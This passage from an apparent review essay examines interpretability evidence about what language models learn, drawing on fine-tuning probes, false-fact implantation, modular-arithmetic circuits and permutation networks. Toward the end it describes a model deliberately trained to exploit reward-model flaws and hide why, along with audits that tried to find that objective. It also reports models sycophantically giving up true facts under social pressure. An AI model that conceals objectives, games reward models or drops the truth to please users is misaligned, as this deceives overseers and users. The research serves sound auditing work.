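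The skull experiment therefore supports the claim that networks with identical behaviour can have different commitments, but it is weak evidence about which kind language models have. Each network draws a single picture and never has to handle anything new, so training by gradient descent didn't favour one mechanism for both sides of the face over two. A language model has to predict text it hasn't seen, which should favour mechanisms that work in many contexts, such as the sentence roles for which McCoy and colleagues found evidence. The networks being compared were also produced in very different ways. Picbreeder's users chose which variants survived, and those who liked faces may well have favoured networks whose variants still looked like faces. A fairer test of gradient descent would be to train many networks on many symmetric pictures, hold some pictures back, and measure how much more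 the loss rises when a weight change breaks the symmetry than when a change of equal size keeps it.

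## Evidence from further training and pressure: what a model resists changing

Changing a weight by hand and measuring the loss shows the change's immediate effect on performance, but not how hard it would be to produce the same change by training or whether it would last. To find out, researchers fine-tune a trained network, training it a little further on a small new dataset, and look at what carries over from its earlier training. With a language model, they can also leave the weights unchanged and try to change what it says through conversation. They can then measure the model's resistance to a change by how many examples, training steps or turns of conversation the change takes.

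### Extrapolating from a few examples

Suppose we fine-tune the toy network, which outputs a, on examples in which b always equals a and the target is 2a. Doubling a, doubling b and adding the two all fit the examples. All three activations are equal on these examples, so gradient descent raises all three weights by the same amount until they sum to 2. The table shows the fine-tuned network's outputs on new inputs where b = −a, alongside those of networks that were trained differently before fine-tuning.

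| Earlier training | Weights before | Weights after | Output when b = −a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output a | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.83, 0.83, 0.33) | 1.33a |
| Output b | (0, 0, 1) | (0.33, 0.33, 1.33) | −0.67a |
| None | (0, 0, 0) | (0.67, 0.67, 0.67) | 0.67a |

Doubling a would give 2a, and doubling b would give −2a. Each trained network favours the input it learned to use, so its extrapolation reveals something about its earlier training. But the untrained network also favours a, only because two units carry it, so this kind of experiment needs an untrained network as a control.

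Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, developed the idea into a method they call an inductive-bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations when the data allow several. Despite its name, the method doesn't read activations. The researcher starts from a world model, a rule that assigns every input to a state. For example, an input might be a list of steps left and right along a line of five positions, and its state the position where the walk ends. The procedure is then:

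1. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune the network on 100 inputs with these labels.
3. Record its predictions on other inputs.
4. Start again from the original network with new random labels, until there are 100 fine-tuned versions.

Two scores summarise the results:

respecting states = P(same prediction | same state)

distinguishing states = 1 − P(same prediction | different states).

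Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 1 is a perfect score. A network that always made the same prediction would respect states perfectly without distinguishing any, and one that predicted at random would do the reverse.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

The main example was a transformer with 109 million parameters, trained to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. On new systems, its R² was above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect, and its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last position.

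In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's future path depends on the masses and on its position and velocity relative to the sun, so Vafa and colleagues defined the state as these quantities. They fine-tuned the network on 100 small datasets whose targets were linear functions of the state. The network often extrapolated differently for orbits in nearly the same state, and similarly for orbits in very different states.

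They then fine-tuned it to predict gravitational force. Given the true forces at 1 per cent of the points on our own solar system's orbits, it predicted the rest poorly. For a larger set of systems, they used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits the data, to find the law behind its predictions. Newton's law is F ∝ m1·m2/r². For one sample of predictions, the search returned cos(cos(2.19·m1)), which doesn't depend on distance. Four other samples gave four other formulas. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from the predictions of a simple method that had access to the true state.

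Vafa and colleagues' experiment is evidence that the network's predictions don't follow Newton's law, but it doesn't establish their further conclusion that the network extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The five samples were random draws of 1,000 predictions from the same network on the same test set, so the relation between its predictions and the true state was the same in each. The search for a formula more likely gave varying results because no short formula fits the predictions.

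Another difficulty is that the positions contain almost no information about a planet's mass, which is one of the factors in the force. A light planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, and the simulation left out the planets' pull on one another. But this can't explain the whole failure. In the solar-system test, Vafa and colleagues scaled the forces within each orbit, which removes the masses. In the larger test, they supplied two true values for every test system. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, and the search still returned an incorrect law, m1·e^(−r).

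A more general objection is that a network might compute the state even if a small amount of fine-tuning is not enough to connect it to a new output. Vafa and colleagues also tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three language models from 2025. They gave each model a planet's positions at 450 times and the strength of the force at ten of them, without saying that those ten numbers were forces. Most of the predictions for the remaining times were poor. These models can surely state Newton's law when asked, but they failed to apply it to unlabelled numbers, which is different from not having learned it.

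### Othello boards and legal moves

In the board game Othello, results from the inductive-bias probe seem to conflict with those from decoding. Earlier researchers had trained networks on lists of moves and could decode the state of the board from the networks' activations. Vafa and colleagues trained five types of network on 20 million games, and the moves they predicted were nearly always legal. But when the probe used the board as the state, the transformer scored 0.70 for respecting it, about the same as an untrained transformer (0.71), and 0.62 for distinguishing boards, compared with 0.84 for the untrained one.

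One study suggests that networks trained to predict moves in a board game generalise by legal moves rather than by the exact board. Two different boards can allow the same moves, and the transformer distinguished such pairs less well (0.46) than pairs with different legal moves (0.63). Networks fine-tuned to reconstruct the board often put pieces in the wrong place but got the set of legal moves right. Preserving the legal moves looks like a commitment, since predicting an illegal move raises the loss, while a misplaced piece that leaves the legal moves unchanged does not affect the loss on that turn.

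However, the scores depend heavily on the number of fine-tuning examples, which makes them less reliable than they look. As that number rose from 10 to 500, the transformer's score for respecting boards fell from 0.86 to 0.58, and its score for distinguishing them rose from 0.36 to 0.85.

Vafa and colleagues also report that networks with better scores are better at learning new tasks about the board, but the accuracies in their tables show the opposite. They divide the first score by one minus the second, and give the size but not the sign of this ratio's correlation with performance on three tasks. Recalculating the correlations from the accuracies gives the same sizes (0.48, 0.65 and 0.96), but all three are negative. An untrained network with erratic predictions accounts for part of this, though the correlations stay negative without it. Training on Othello still clearly helped with these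 tasks. It raised the transformer's accuracy at telling which player had more pieces from 75 to 96 per cent without improving either score, so a low score doesn't mean that a network has learned nothing useful about the board.

### Implanting false facts

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to change what a language model treats as true and measured how well the change held. They call this belief depth. It covers whether the model uses an implanted fact in related tasks, whether it keeps to the fact when challenged, and whether its activations resemble those for facts it learned in the ordinary way. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, by three methods:

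- **Prompting** put a persuasive account of the fact into the model's standing instructions. They wrote 20 versions and kept the best.
- **Mechanistic editing** used a method called AlphaEdit to change selected weights directly, so that a subject such as "the best temperature for baking a cake" led to a new answer, 450°F instead of 350°F.
- **Synthetic document fine-tuning** trained the model on 40,000 machine-written articles, textbook passages and other texts that supported the fact, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

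Mechanistic editing did badly throughout, often implanting one consequence of a fact without the others. Prompted models used the false facts in tasks such as writing code for a smart oven, but often abandoned them during a four-turn debate with a second model. Models trained on the documents used the facts about as readily and mostly kept them, even when told that they had just learned something false and should rely on common sense. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, letting the model reason for up to 1,200 tokens before answering made almost no difference.

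The exceptions were mainly facts that contradict basic knowledge. One model learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law. It used this law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

The contrast between plausible and implausible facts is better evidence of commitment than any single success or failure. Slocum and colleagues used the same training recipe for each fact, so neither the learning rate nor the number of documents can explain why a false story about a golfer held up better than a false law of gravity. The cause must be what the model had learned before, or how convincing the documents could be for each fact. Perhaps much of the model's other knowledge depends on the inverse-square law, or perhaps the law appeared more often in its original training text. To separate these explanations, we would need facts that appear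 equally often in that text but differ in how much other knowledge depends on them.

A linear probe trained on true and false statements of general knowledge classified most implanted facts as true, whether they came from documents or only from a prompt, so it missed a difference that had appeared in the debates. Slocum and colleagues then implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model. They trained stricter probes to separate true statements from false ones, including the implanted facts, and tested each probe on a topic it had not seen. When the facts had been implanted through document training, these probes detected most of the false ones but missed the most plausible, including all those about events after the model's original training data ended. Even the successful detections may not have been signs of disbelief, because the synthetic documents contained more words expressing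 surprise than ordinary web text does, and the probes may have picked up a trace of that.

### Where a fact is and where to change it

AlphaEdit belongs to a family of methods that try to change a fact by editing the weights where the model stores it. Researchers often use causal tracing, a form of patching, to find that place. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that the results of causal tracing did not predict where editing worked best. It also points out that a successful edit in the suggested place doesn't show that the place was necessary, or that no other place would have worked better.

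The toy network shows how this can happen. Patching h3 never changes the output, so tracing would point to h1 and h2. But if we want the network to output a + b, the only useful weight to change is the one on h3. Tracing misses h3 because it looks for the parts that carry information now, and an edit may need information that the network currently ignores. Editing is therefore a poor test of tracing, and the mismatch is not evidence that tracing is wrong about the existing mechanism.

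Slocum and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since their most successful method did not try to locate the fact. However, their comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage, because it works on single statements, so they had to break a detailed story into many of them.

### Returning to earlier behaviour

Models can also lose what fine-tuning has taught them. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that a model tends to return to the behaviour it acquired in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. (This is a different team from the one that measured curvature in Pythia-1B.) Alignment here means later training that makes a model behave as its developers intend. The team calls this tendency to return elasticity, by analogy with a spring, and looks for two signs of it.

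"Language Models Resist Alignment" tests for resistance, a model's tendency to keep its earlier behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned Llama models, saved three successive versions of each, and recorded every version's answers to new prompts. They then trained earlier versions on later versions' answers, and later versions on earlier versions' answers. The loss was lower in the second case in all 27 comparisons, for example 0.159 against 0.202 for Llama 2 7B on one dataset. However, some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions also use different texts as targets, so if the earlier versions' answers are more predictable, any model trained on them will have a lower loss.

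The other sign is rebound. Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a desired behaviour, such as safe answers or positive film reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models with more of the desired training scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster and ended up lower. The faster fall is to be expected, because in the toy network each step of gradient descent removes a fixed share of the remaining distance to the target, so a weight that starts further away moves faster. But a weight that moves this way never overtakes one that started closer, so the lower final scores need another explanation. Rebound was also stronger in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, and in models with more pretraining data.

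Ji and colleagues attribute elasticity to the relative sizes of the training datasets. They treat the model as a program that compresses all its training data together, and derive that a small disturbance changes its fit to each dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. If pretraining used 1,000 times as much text as alignment, the fit to the alignment data would change about 1,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) adopts this account and adds that the new examples with the largest gradients do most to trigger the reversion.

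But the derivation assumes that the model learns from all the data at once. During fine-tuning, the pretraining text no longer contributes to the loss. Any pull back towards that text must come from the pretrained weights, which the theory doesn't describe.

### What else makes a network hard to change

If the amount of data is the right explanation, resistance may reflect how often a model saw something rather than what role it plays. Training speed also depends on details that have little to do with what a network has learned. Suppose we retrain the toy network to output b instead of a, with a learning rate (the number that scales each step) of 0.1. The combined weight on a gets to within 0.1 of its new target in 5 steps, while the weight on b takes 11. They differ only because a has two copies whose weights move together. With half the learning rate, they take 11 and 22 steps.

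Networks that compute the same function can differ in how easily training changes them. Suppose a network outputs u·v·a, where u and v are trained weights and u·v = 1. In a small training step, the product u·v changes at a rate proportional to u² + v², which is 2 when u = v = 1 but about 100 when u = 10 and v = 0.1. The second network changes about 50 times as fast, so comparing the number of training steps across different models can be very misleading. It is safer to compare two changes to the same model under the same training, as Slocum and colleagues did with plausible and implausible facts.

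### Pressure in conversation

In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) applied pressure through conversation, without changing the weights. They define core beliefs as convictions that many others depend on and that people tend to protect even when they can't answer an objection. Their five candidates were that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is round, that evolution is true, that the Moon landings happened and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026.

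They offered no evidence against the propositions in their challenges. In some, they argued that the model only repeats its training data and so knows nothing. In others, they appealed to friendship and trust, exploited the model's earlier concessions or criticised its style of arguing. Sokol and colleagues counted the model as capitulating if it endorsed the falsehood or openly suspended judgement, but not if it merely became less certain.

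Every model capitulated under some form of pressure. The 2025 models usually did so within three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship were enough. After one such appeal, DeepSeek Reasoner replied, "The Earth is flat." Some newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, withstood such appeals but eventually yielded to sceptical arguments about whether they could know anything.

A single capitulation in five runs counted as failure, which is a low threshold, and Sokol and colleagues don't report how often models capitulated. According to a figure caption, each run continued through all 20 challenges, but according to the methods section, runs stopped at the first capitulation. If all 20 challenges were used, each model had up to 100 opportunities to fail on each proposition. A model that lapsed at random on 1 per cent of turns would then fail at least once on 63 per cent of propositions.

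Sokol and colleagues also didn't put unimportant facts through the same conversations, which is the most important control here. Without it, we can't tell whether 2 + 2 = 4 had any special protection. They acknowledge this, and also that they didn't test people.

Sycophancy, a trained tendency to agree with users regardless of the truth, may explain much of the result. Developers say they have trained newer models to be less sycophantic. If that is why the newer models withstood appeals to friendship, the older models' failures are better evidence of their sycophancy than of their arithmetic. Sokol and colleagues caution that they can't identify the cause. They add, reasonably, that a commitment could be central to a model even if it came from late training.

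Whether a model gives up a claim depends partly on the type of pressure. Slocum and colleagues' models defended a false oven temperature against specific counter-arguments, while Sokol and colleagues' models gave up true arithmetic without being shown any evidence against it. These results don't show that the oven temperature was the deeper commitment, because the studies used different models and applied different pressure. The first tested resistance to argument about the facts, and the second mostly tested resistance to general scepticism and social pressure.

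### Whether claims about belief need behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that internal evidence isn't enough to find out what a model believes. They start from a proposal that an internal state counts as a belief if it is generally accurate, fits with the system's other beliefs, occurs across many subjects and guides what the system does. Much of the search for such states relies on probes.

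Their main objection is that a state could pass these tests and still be only an acceptance, which means treating something as true for a practical purpose. For example, a lawyer may act as if her client is innocent without believing it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, while acceptances vary with what is at stake. To tell them apart, we have to vary the evidence and the stakes and observe the behaviour. For a language model, that means changing its training, instructions, prompts, tools and how much of the earlier conversation it can see.

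Friedman and Duede support this with an example from neuroscience. Some fish find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in their own electric field. Researchers had studied their responses to signals that covered the whole fish. They realised that prey produces much narrower signals only when they observed fish catching it. Using these narrower signals led them to a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed. Friedman and Duede think that behaviour across varied settings should guide internal methods, not replace them.

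Slocum and colleagues' results support this argument. The ordinary truth probe gave much the same results for facts from prompts and facts from documents. Only the challenges showed how easily the model dropped the prompted facts, which makes them look very much like acceptances.

Behaviour alone can't distinguish between different internal solutions, such as the toy network's equivalent weights (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.9, 0.1, 0). Sokol and colleagues face the same problem in practice. A model that says the Earth is flat may have changed its position, but it may also be following an instruction, going along with the user or losing track of what it said earlier. They excluded explicitly hypothetical answers, but a model can answer hypothetically without saying so.

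Friedman and Duede could reply that a difference with no effect on behaviour doesn't matter for deciding whether to trust a model. That is reasonable for the two toy networks, at least until somebody edits or retrains them. It is less reassuring if two language models behave alike in every conversation anyone has tried, but one has also learned a response to a trigger that nobody has tested.

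## Known-answer tests: where the methods agree and where they clash

When a method finds no hidden trigger in a language model, either the method is weak or there is no trigger. Known-answer tests remove this doubt by using networks whose learned solution or hidden behaviour the experimenters already know. The smallest of these networks do arithmetic that researchers understand completely, though researchers have still disagreed about how the networks do it.

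### Clocks and pizzas

Modular addition wraps around, so 8 + 6 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock. Researchers train a small network on part of the addition table and test it on the rest. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the solution that such networks find, which is to place the numbers on a circle and add angles. For numbers from 0 to n − 1, the network represents a as

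(cos ka, sin ka), with k = 2πf/n,

where the frequency f is how many times the whole list of numbers winds round the circle. It then gives each possible answer c the score

cos(k(a + b − c)),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is right.

With one circle, the right answer barely outscores the closest wrong ones. When n = 59 and f = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.994. A circle with f = 15 separates neighbours well but barely separates numbers that are four apart, because four steps go almost exactly once round it. If the network adds the two scores, the right answer gets 2 and the highest-scoring wrong answer gets 1.905, so the margin grows from 0.006 to 0.095. Trained networks use several frequencies for this reason.

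*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) showed that networks can combine the two angles in different ways. A "clock" network multiplies the coordinates, using the fact that cos ka · cos kb − sin ka · sin kb equals cos(k(a + b)). A "pizza" network only averages the two points, which gives

cos(k(a − b)/2) · (cos(k(a + b)/2), sin(k(a + b)/2)).

This point lies at half the required angle, so a later layer has to double it. The final score is then

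|cos(k(a − b)/2)| · cos(k(a + b − c)).

On a twelve-hour clock with f = 1, the numbers 3 and 9 lie opposite each other. Their average is the centre of the circle, so every answer scores zero. A pizza network needs other frequencies to add this pair, but a clock network does not.

*The Clock and the Pizza* confirmed the doubling by running every input through the layer, without explaining how the layer does it. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) supplies an explanation. Suppose the averaged point lies at angle u, and each neuron has a preferred angle φ and an output weight of cos 2φ. If the preferred angles are evenly spaced, the neurons' contributions add up to

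Σ ReLU(cos(u − φ)) · cos 2φ ∝ cos 2u.

In effect the layer does numerical integration, with each neuron supplying one sample of the curve.

Feature extraction would have trouble distinguishing the two designs. According to *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), both represent a single number with the same formula and differ only in what happens next. A probe on those representations would find the same circles in both.

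The output scores are also similar. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found that the clock formula explains 81 per cent of the variance in artificial pizza scores, and that the pizza formula does equally well on clock scores. The fit is this close because the formulas differ only by the factor |cos(k(a − b)/2)|. The share explained is the square of that factor's average, (2/π)², divided by the average of its square, 1/2, which is 8/π², or about 0.81. A researcher who considered only the clock formula could therefore report a good fit for a network that doesn't use it.

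A better test checks whether the right answer's score depends on a − b, which is a weakness of pizza networks. When a − b is fixed, the score should hardly vary in a pizza network, but in a clock network it should vary about as much as it does overall. On a measure of this kind, *The Clock and the Pizza* reported 0.85 for a clock network and 0.17 for a pizza network. The networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered* scored between 0.976 and 0.990. Adding pizza terms to the clock formula also improved its fit to these networks' scores by at most 0.0012, compared with 0.19 for artificial pizza scores, so they are clearly not pizza networks.

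Whether a network learns the clock or the pizza design depends on its width and on how strongly it uses attention, and the switch between the two is sharp. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both designs carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which would mean that they have learned the same thing at this level of description. The exact theorem implies that we can identify a number below 12 from its remainders on division by 3 and by 4. In a network, neurons with frequency 15 narrow the answer down to numbers about four apart, and neurons with other frequencies pick out one of those.

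*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports a similar finding by Feucht and colleagues in the language model Llama-3.1-8B, which uses circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The model reuses these decimal circles to answer questions such as which month comes six months after August, although a circle with a period of 12 would suit such questions better.

### Two accounts of the same permutations

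There are 120 ways to reorder five objects, called permutations. Applying one permutation after another gives a third, called their product, and the order matters. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), the network receives two permutations, x and y, and has to predict their product xy. It trains on a random 40 per cent of the pairs, leaving 8,640 for testing. The permutations in the test pairs all appear in training, but in different pairs, so a network that does well on the test must have learned something about how permutations combine.

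Chughtai, Chan and Nanda concluded in 2023 that these networks represent permutations as matrices and multiply them. The simplest such matrix is a five-by-five grid of zeros and ones that records where each object goes. To score a candidate answer z, the network would calculate the matrix for xyz⁻¹, where z⁻¹ undoes z, and add up its diagonal. The sum, called the trace, counts the objects that end up where they started, so it reaches 5 only if z is right.

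In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues trained networks of the same design on the same task and came to a different conclusion. Apart from a simple calculation of whether a permutation is odd or even, they found no sign that the networks store or multiply matrices. In their account, neurons detect whether the product has certain properties, such as moving object 1 to place 5. The set of permutations that share such a property is called a coset. In one of their examples, each of the two permutations contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 to a neuron, and the contributions sum to zero if and only if the product has the property. Of the 25 combinations, five sum to zero, ten are positive and ten are negative. ReLU turns the negative sums into zeros, so the neuron detects only half of the cases in which the property is absent. A second neuron with the signs reversed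 detects the other half. Twenty-five properties of this kind are enough to identify any permutation.

The same networks can support both accounts because the two algorithms can produce the same scores. The number of objects that xy and z send to the same place is the number of facts the two permutations share, and it also equals the trace of the permutation matrix for xyz⁻¹. Chughtai and colleagues had found that the networks' scores follow the traces, and Stander and colleagues point out that coset neurons would also produce this correlation.

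To test their own account, they removed every neuron that didn't fit it, which left accuracy unchanged in 126 of 128 networks. Reversing the sign of one permutation's contributions cut accuracy to zero, while reversing both had no effect. They also replaced ReLU with the absolute value, so that one neuron could detect all the cases in which a fact was false. This reduced the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The improvement is striking because the networks were trained with ReLU, and the matrix account gives no reason to expect it.

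Even so, these experiments are weaker evidence than they appear. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated the interventions on a network for which the coset account could not hold, and the results went in the same direction. They think both earlier groups had noticed real properties of single neurons but had not worked out how the neurons combine. For instance, the coset account specifies when a neuron's inputs cancel, but not how large their sum is when they don't, and accuracy depends on that size.

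In their own account, each permutation rearranges a small set of points. The simplest case has five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, each with a height along some fixed direction, and at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of points. For this case, their formula for the score of z simplifies, up to scale, to

constant − total rise,

where the total rise adds up all the upward moves when x⁻¹zy⁻¹ rearranges the points. If z is right, this rearrangement moves nothing and the rise is zero. If z is wrong, some points move, and they can't all move down. As long as the five heights differ, the right answer always gets the highest score.

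This account also explains why Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another, a result that had puzzled the researchers. The first needs a set of only five points, and so 25 neurons, while the second needs ten points and 100 neurons.

### Explanations as proofs

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes comparing rival explanations by turning each into a program that takes the network's weights and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy. The guarantee must hold even if the explanation is false. A record of the program's steps is a mathematical proof of the guarantee, so a faster program gives a shorter proof. One explanation is better than another if it yields a tighter guarantee or a shorter proof.

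For example, the imperfect version of the toy network from earlier sections, with weights (0.5, 0.5, 0.2), outputs a + 0.2b. We count an output as right if it has the same sign as a. We could check all four combinations of a and b, or we could use the explanation that the network outputs a and ignores b, and check only a = 1 and a = −1. In both cases the idealised output is 1 away from zero, and the neglected term can shift it by at most 0.2, so all four answers must be right.

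If the last weight were 1.2, the true accuracy would be 50 per cent, but the same argument would guarantee nothing because it could not rule out the neglected term reversing every answer. In the version that works, the proof is short because b hardly matters.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These networks give a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, and copy whatever they attend to. The table shows how much accuracy different proofs could guarantee on average.

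| What the proof uses | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it runs all 16.8 million inputs | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ |
| The division of the network into attention, copying and a direct path | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Also how attention and copying work | 70.2% | 2²¹ |

Dividing the network into its paths makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the accuracy it guarantees by less than five points. Shorter proofs guarantee less because they must assume that whatever the explanation leaves out does as much harm as possible. Gross and colleagues call what is left out structureless noise. It does little harm in practice, but the worst-case errors compound from one part of the network to the next.

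*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it rewards accuracy and simplicity together and can test explanations from any other method. An intervention, by contrast, doesn't measure how much an explanation simplifies the network.

Wu and colleagues tested two explanations of 100 networks trained on permutations of five objects by turning each explanation into a proof of minimum accuracy. The proof based on cosets could guarantee no accuracy above 0 per cent for any network. The proof based on their own account guaranteed at least 95 per cent for 45 networks, in about a third of the time needed to run every input. This second proof is fast because the idealised network's scores depend only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, so checking one pair of permutations is enough to cover all 14,400. Most of the work is bounding the difference between the idealised network and the real one.

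Wu and colleagues' proof also guaranteed nothing for about half of the networks. When they inspected these networks, they found that many departed from the account. In some, different neurons used different directions to set the heights of the points. In others, some pairs of points had no neuron. The 55 networks with neither fault had an average guarantee of 91.7 per cent. All 100 networks had satisfied the earlier groups' neuron-level descriptions, so the proofs revealed departures that those descriptions had missed.

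The networks with inconsistent directions also had a higher loss and larger weights. This is the closest evidence of a commitment in these experiments, but it compares networks from separate training runs. To measure the effect of violating it on loss, someone would have to make the directions inconsistent inside a good network and compare the rise in loss with the rise from an equally large change that keeps them consistent.

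A guarantee of 0 per cent counts against an explanation less than a high guarantee counts for it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that turning an informal account into a proof involves choices, and that they may have been too pessimistic about cosets. In the experiments on finding the largest number, a cruder treatment of one small component cut a guarantee from 63.3 per cent to 0.0003 per cent, with about the same number of operations. The method also needs an exact definition of the right answer for every input, which exists for arithmetic but not for most of what language models do.

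### States that a predictor has to keep apart

In another kind of known-answer test, the experimenters know the process that generates the data. They can then calculate which distinctions an ideal predictor must keep, and what it would cost to lose one. Suppose the source can be in several states, where state i occurs with frequency πᵢ and calls for the prediction pᵢ. A predictor that can't tell these states apart does best by predicting their average, p̄. Its loss rises by

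Σ πᵢ · D(pᵢ ‖ p̄),

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra surprisal from predicting p̄ when pᵢ is correct.

For example, suppose a source has two equally common states that produce heads with probability 0.9 and 0.1. The average prediction is 0.5, and for the first state the divergence is

0.9 · log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 bits.

By symmetry, the second state gives the same number, so merging the two increases the average loss by 0.53 bits per prediction. If the second state occurred only once in a thousand predictions, the increase would be 0.0025 bits, so here too, losing something rare would barely change the average loss.

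Two states can also give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. Consider a source that produces two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The second bit is random whether the first was 0 or 1, so merging the two states that follow the first bit doesn't make the next prediction any worse. But a predictor that has lost the first bit can't work out the third, which leaves a full bit of uncertainty. The formula must therefore compare predictions of everything that follows, not only of the next symbol.

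Shai, Marzen and colleagues looked for such distinctions in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024). They trained transformers on sources whose state an observer can't see directly. The best an observer can do is assign a probability to each possible state and update these probabilities after every symbol. Each set of probabilities is called a belief. With three states, each belief is a point in a triangle, and for one of the sources the possible beliefs form a fractal. The researchers fitted a linear regression from the network's activations to the beliefs. Its predictions reproduced the fractal, which became clearer as training went on. For a source with the two-random-bits rule, linear regression also recovered distinct beliefs that give the same prediction for the next symbol, but only when it used activations from several layers together.

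The penalty for merging does not require this second result, because a transformer can look back at earlier symbols. It could discard the first bit after reading it and retrieve it when it has to predict the third. In a later paper, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that the patterns in a network's activations partly differ from ideal beliefs because attention processes earlier symbols in parallel, while an ideal observer updates after each one.

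The regression is still a probe, so it shows that the beliefs can be decoded but not that the network uses them. To test this further, an experimenter could replace the activations for two beliefs with their average and compare the rise in loss with the exact rise calculated for merging them. A smaller rise would mean that the network was recovering the distinction from somewhere else, and a larger one would mean that the edit had damaged something besides the distinction.

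### From benchmarks to planted objectives

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, to compare methods on language models. One half tests how well methods find the circuit that carries out a task. The best methods either estimated each part's effect from gradients or learned which parts to switch off. The other half tests how well methods find where a model stores a particular variable, such as the carried digit in addition. The most successful method used labelled examples and interventions to learn the relevant directions, while SAE latents did no better than single neurons.

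Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, summarise MIB as showing that attribution methods often beat SAE latents at locating circuits, which seems to conflate MIB's two halves. Comparing SAE latents with neurons is more informative for the dispute over dictionaries, since neither comes from training on the variable in question. For most of its tasks, though, MIB is only partly a known-answer test, because the experimenters know an algorithm that would solve the task but not whether the language model uses it.

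Experimenters can be surer of the answer if they train it into the model themselves. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what it was. The objective was to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's replies during training. The model's training texts included invented documents about a paper listing 52 such flaws, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them and conceal its reason for doing so. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

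SAEs helped in that audit, but their contribution is less clear. In later experiments with automated auditors, an SAE was useful only if its training data included the invented documents, so it may have worked largely as a way of searching them.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) tests a new method on the same planted objective. A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model being studied. One copy describes an activation in a few sentences, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from those sentences alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The method resembles an SAE, but uses ordinary text in place of a dictionary of latents. Its reconstructions account for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations.

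The training rewards only reconstruction, so the text may be false. It often contains invented details, such as a quotation that appears nowhere in the input. Fraser-Taliante and colleagues found that statements were right more often when they described broad themes rather than specifics, or when they recurred at several positions, and they recommend giving such statements more weight.

In an audit reported in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a language model investigated the target and succeeded if it discovered that the target knew its odd habits exploited flaws in reward models. Auditors with the new method but no training data succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time. Without the method, they succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. SAE latents revealed single habits, including the one about chocolate, but not the idea that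 connected them.

That is a real improvement, but the method still failed in at least 85 per cent of attempts. When auditors could search the pretraining texts, which contained the invented documents, searching worked well and the new method added nothing. The results also depended on the layer. Text generated from a later layer mentioned particular habits but not the reason for them. A language model graded the audits, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had adjusted its instructions until it agreed with their marking of 22 reports, so its agreement with them is not an independent check.

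A success is also hard to interpret, because the copy that writes the sentences starts with the target's own weights, which contain what the target learned from the invented documents. The copy might infer the hidden objective from a hint in the activation and fill in the rest from its own knowledge. This may not matter to an auditor who only wants to know what the model has learned, but we can't conclude that the activation contained everything in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and add that the method can't currently reveal the geometry of representations or the algorithms a model uses. It therefore couldn't have distinguished the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm.

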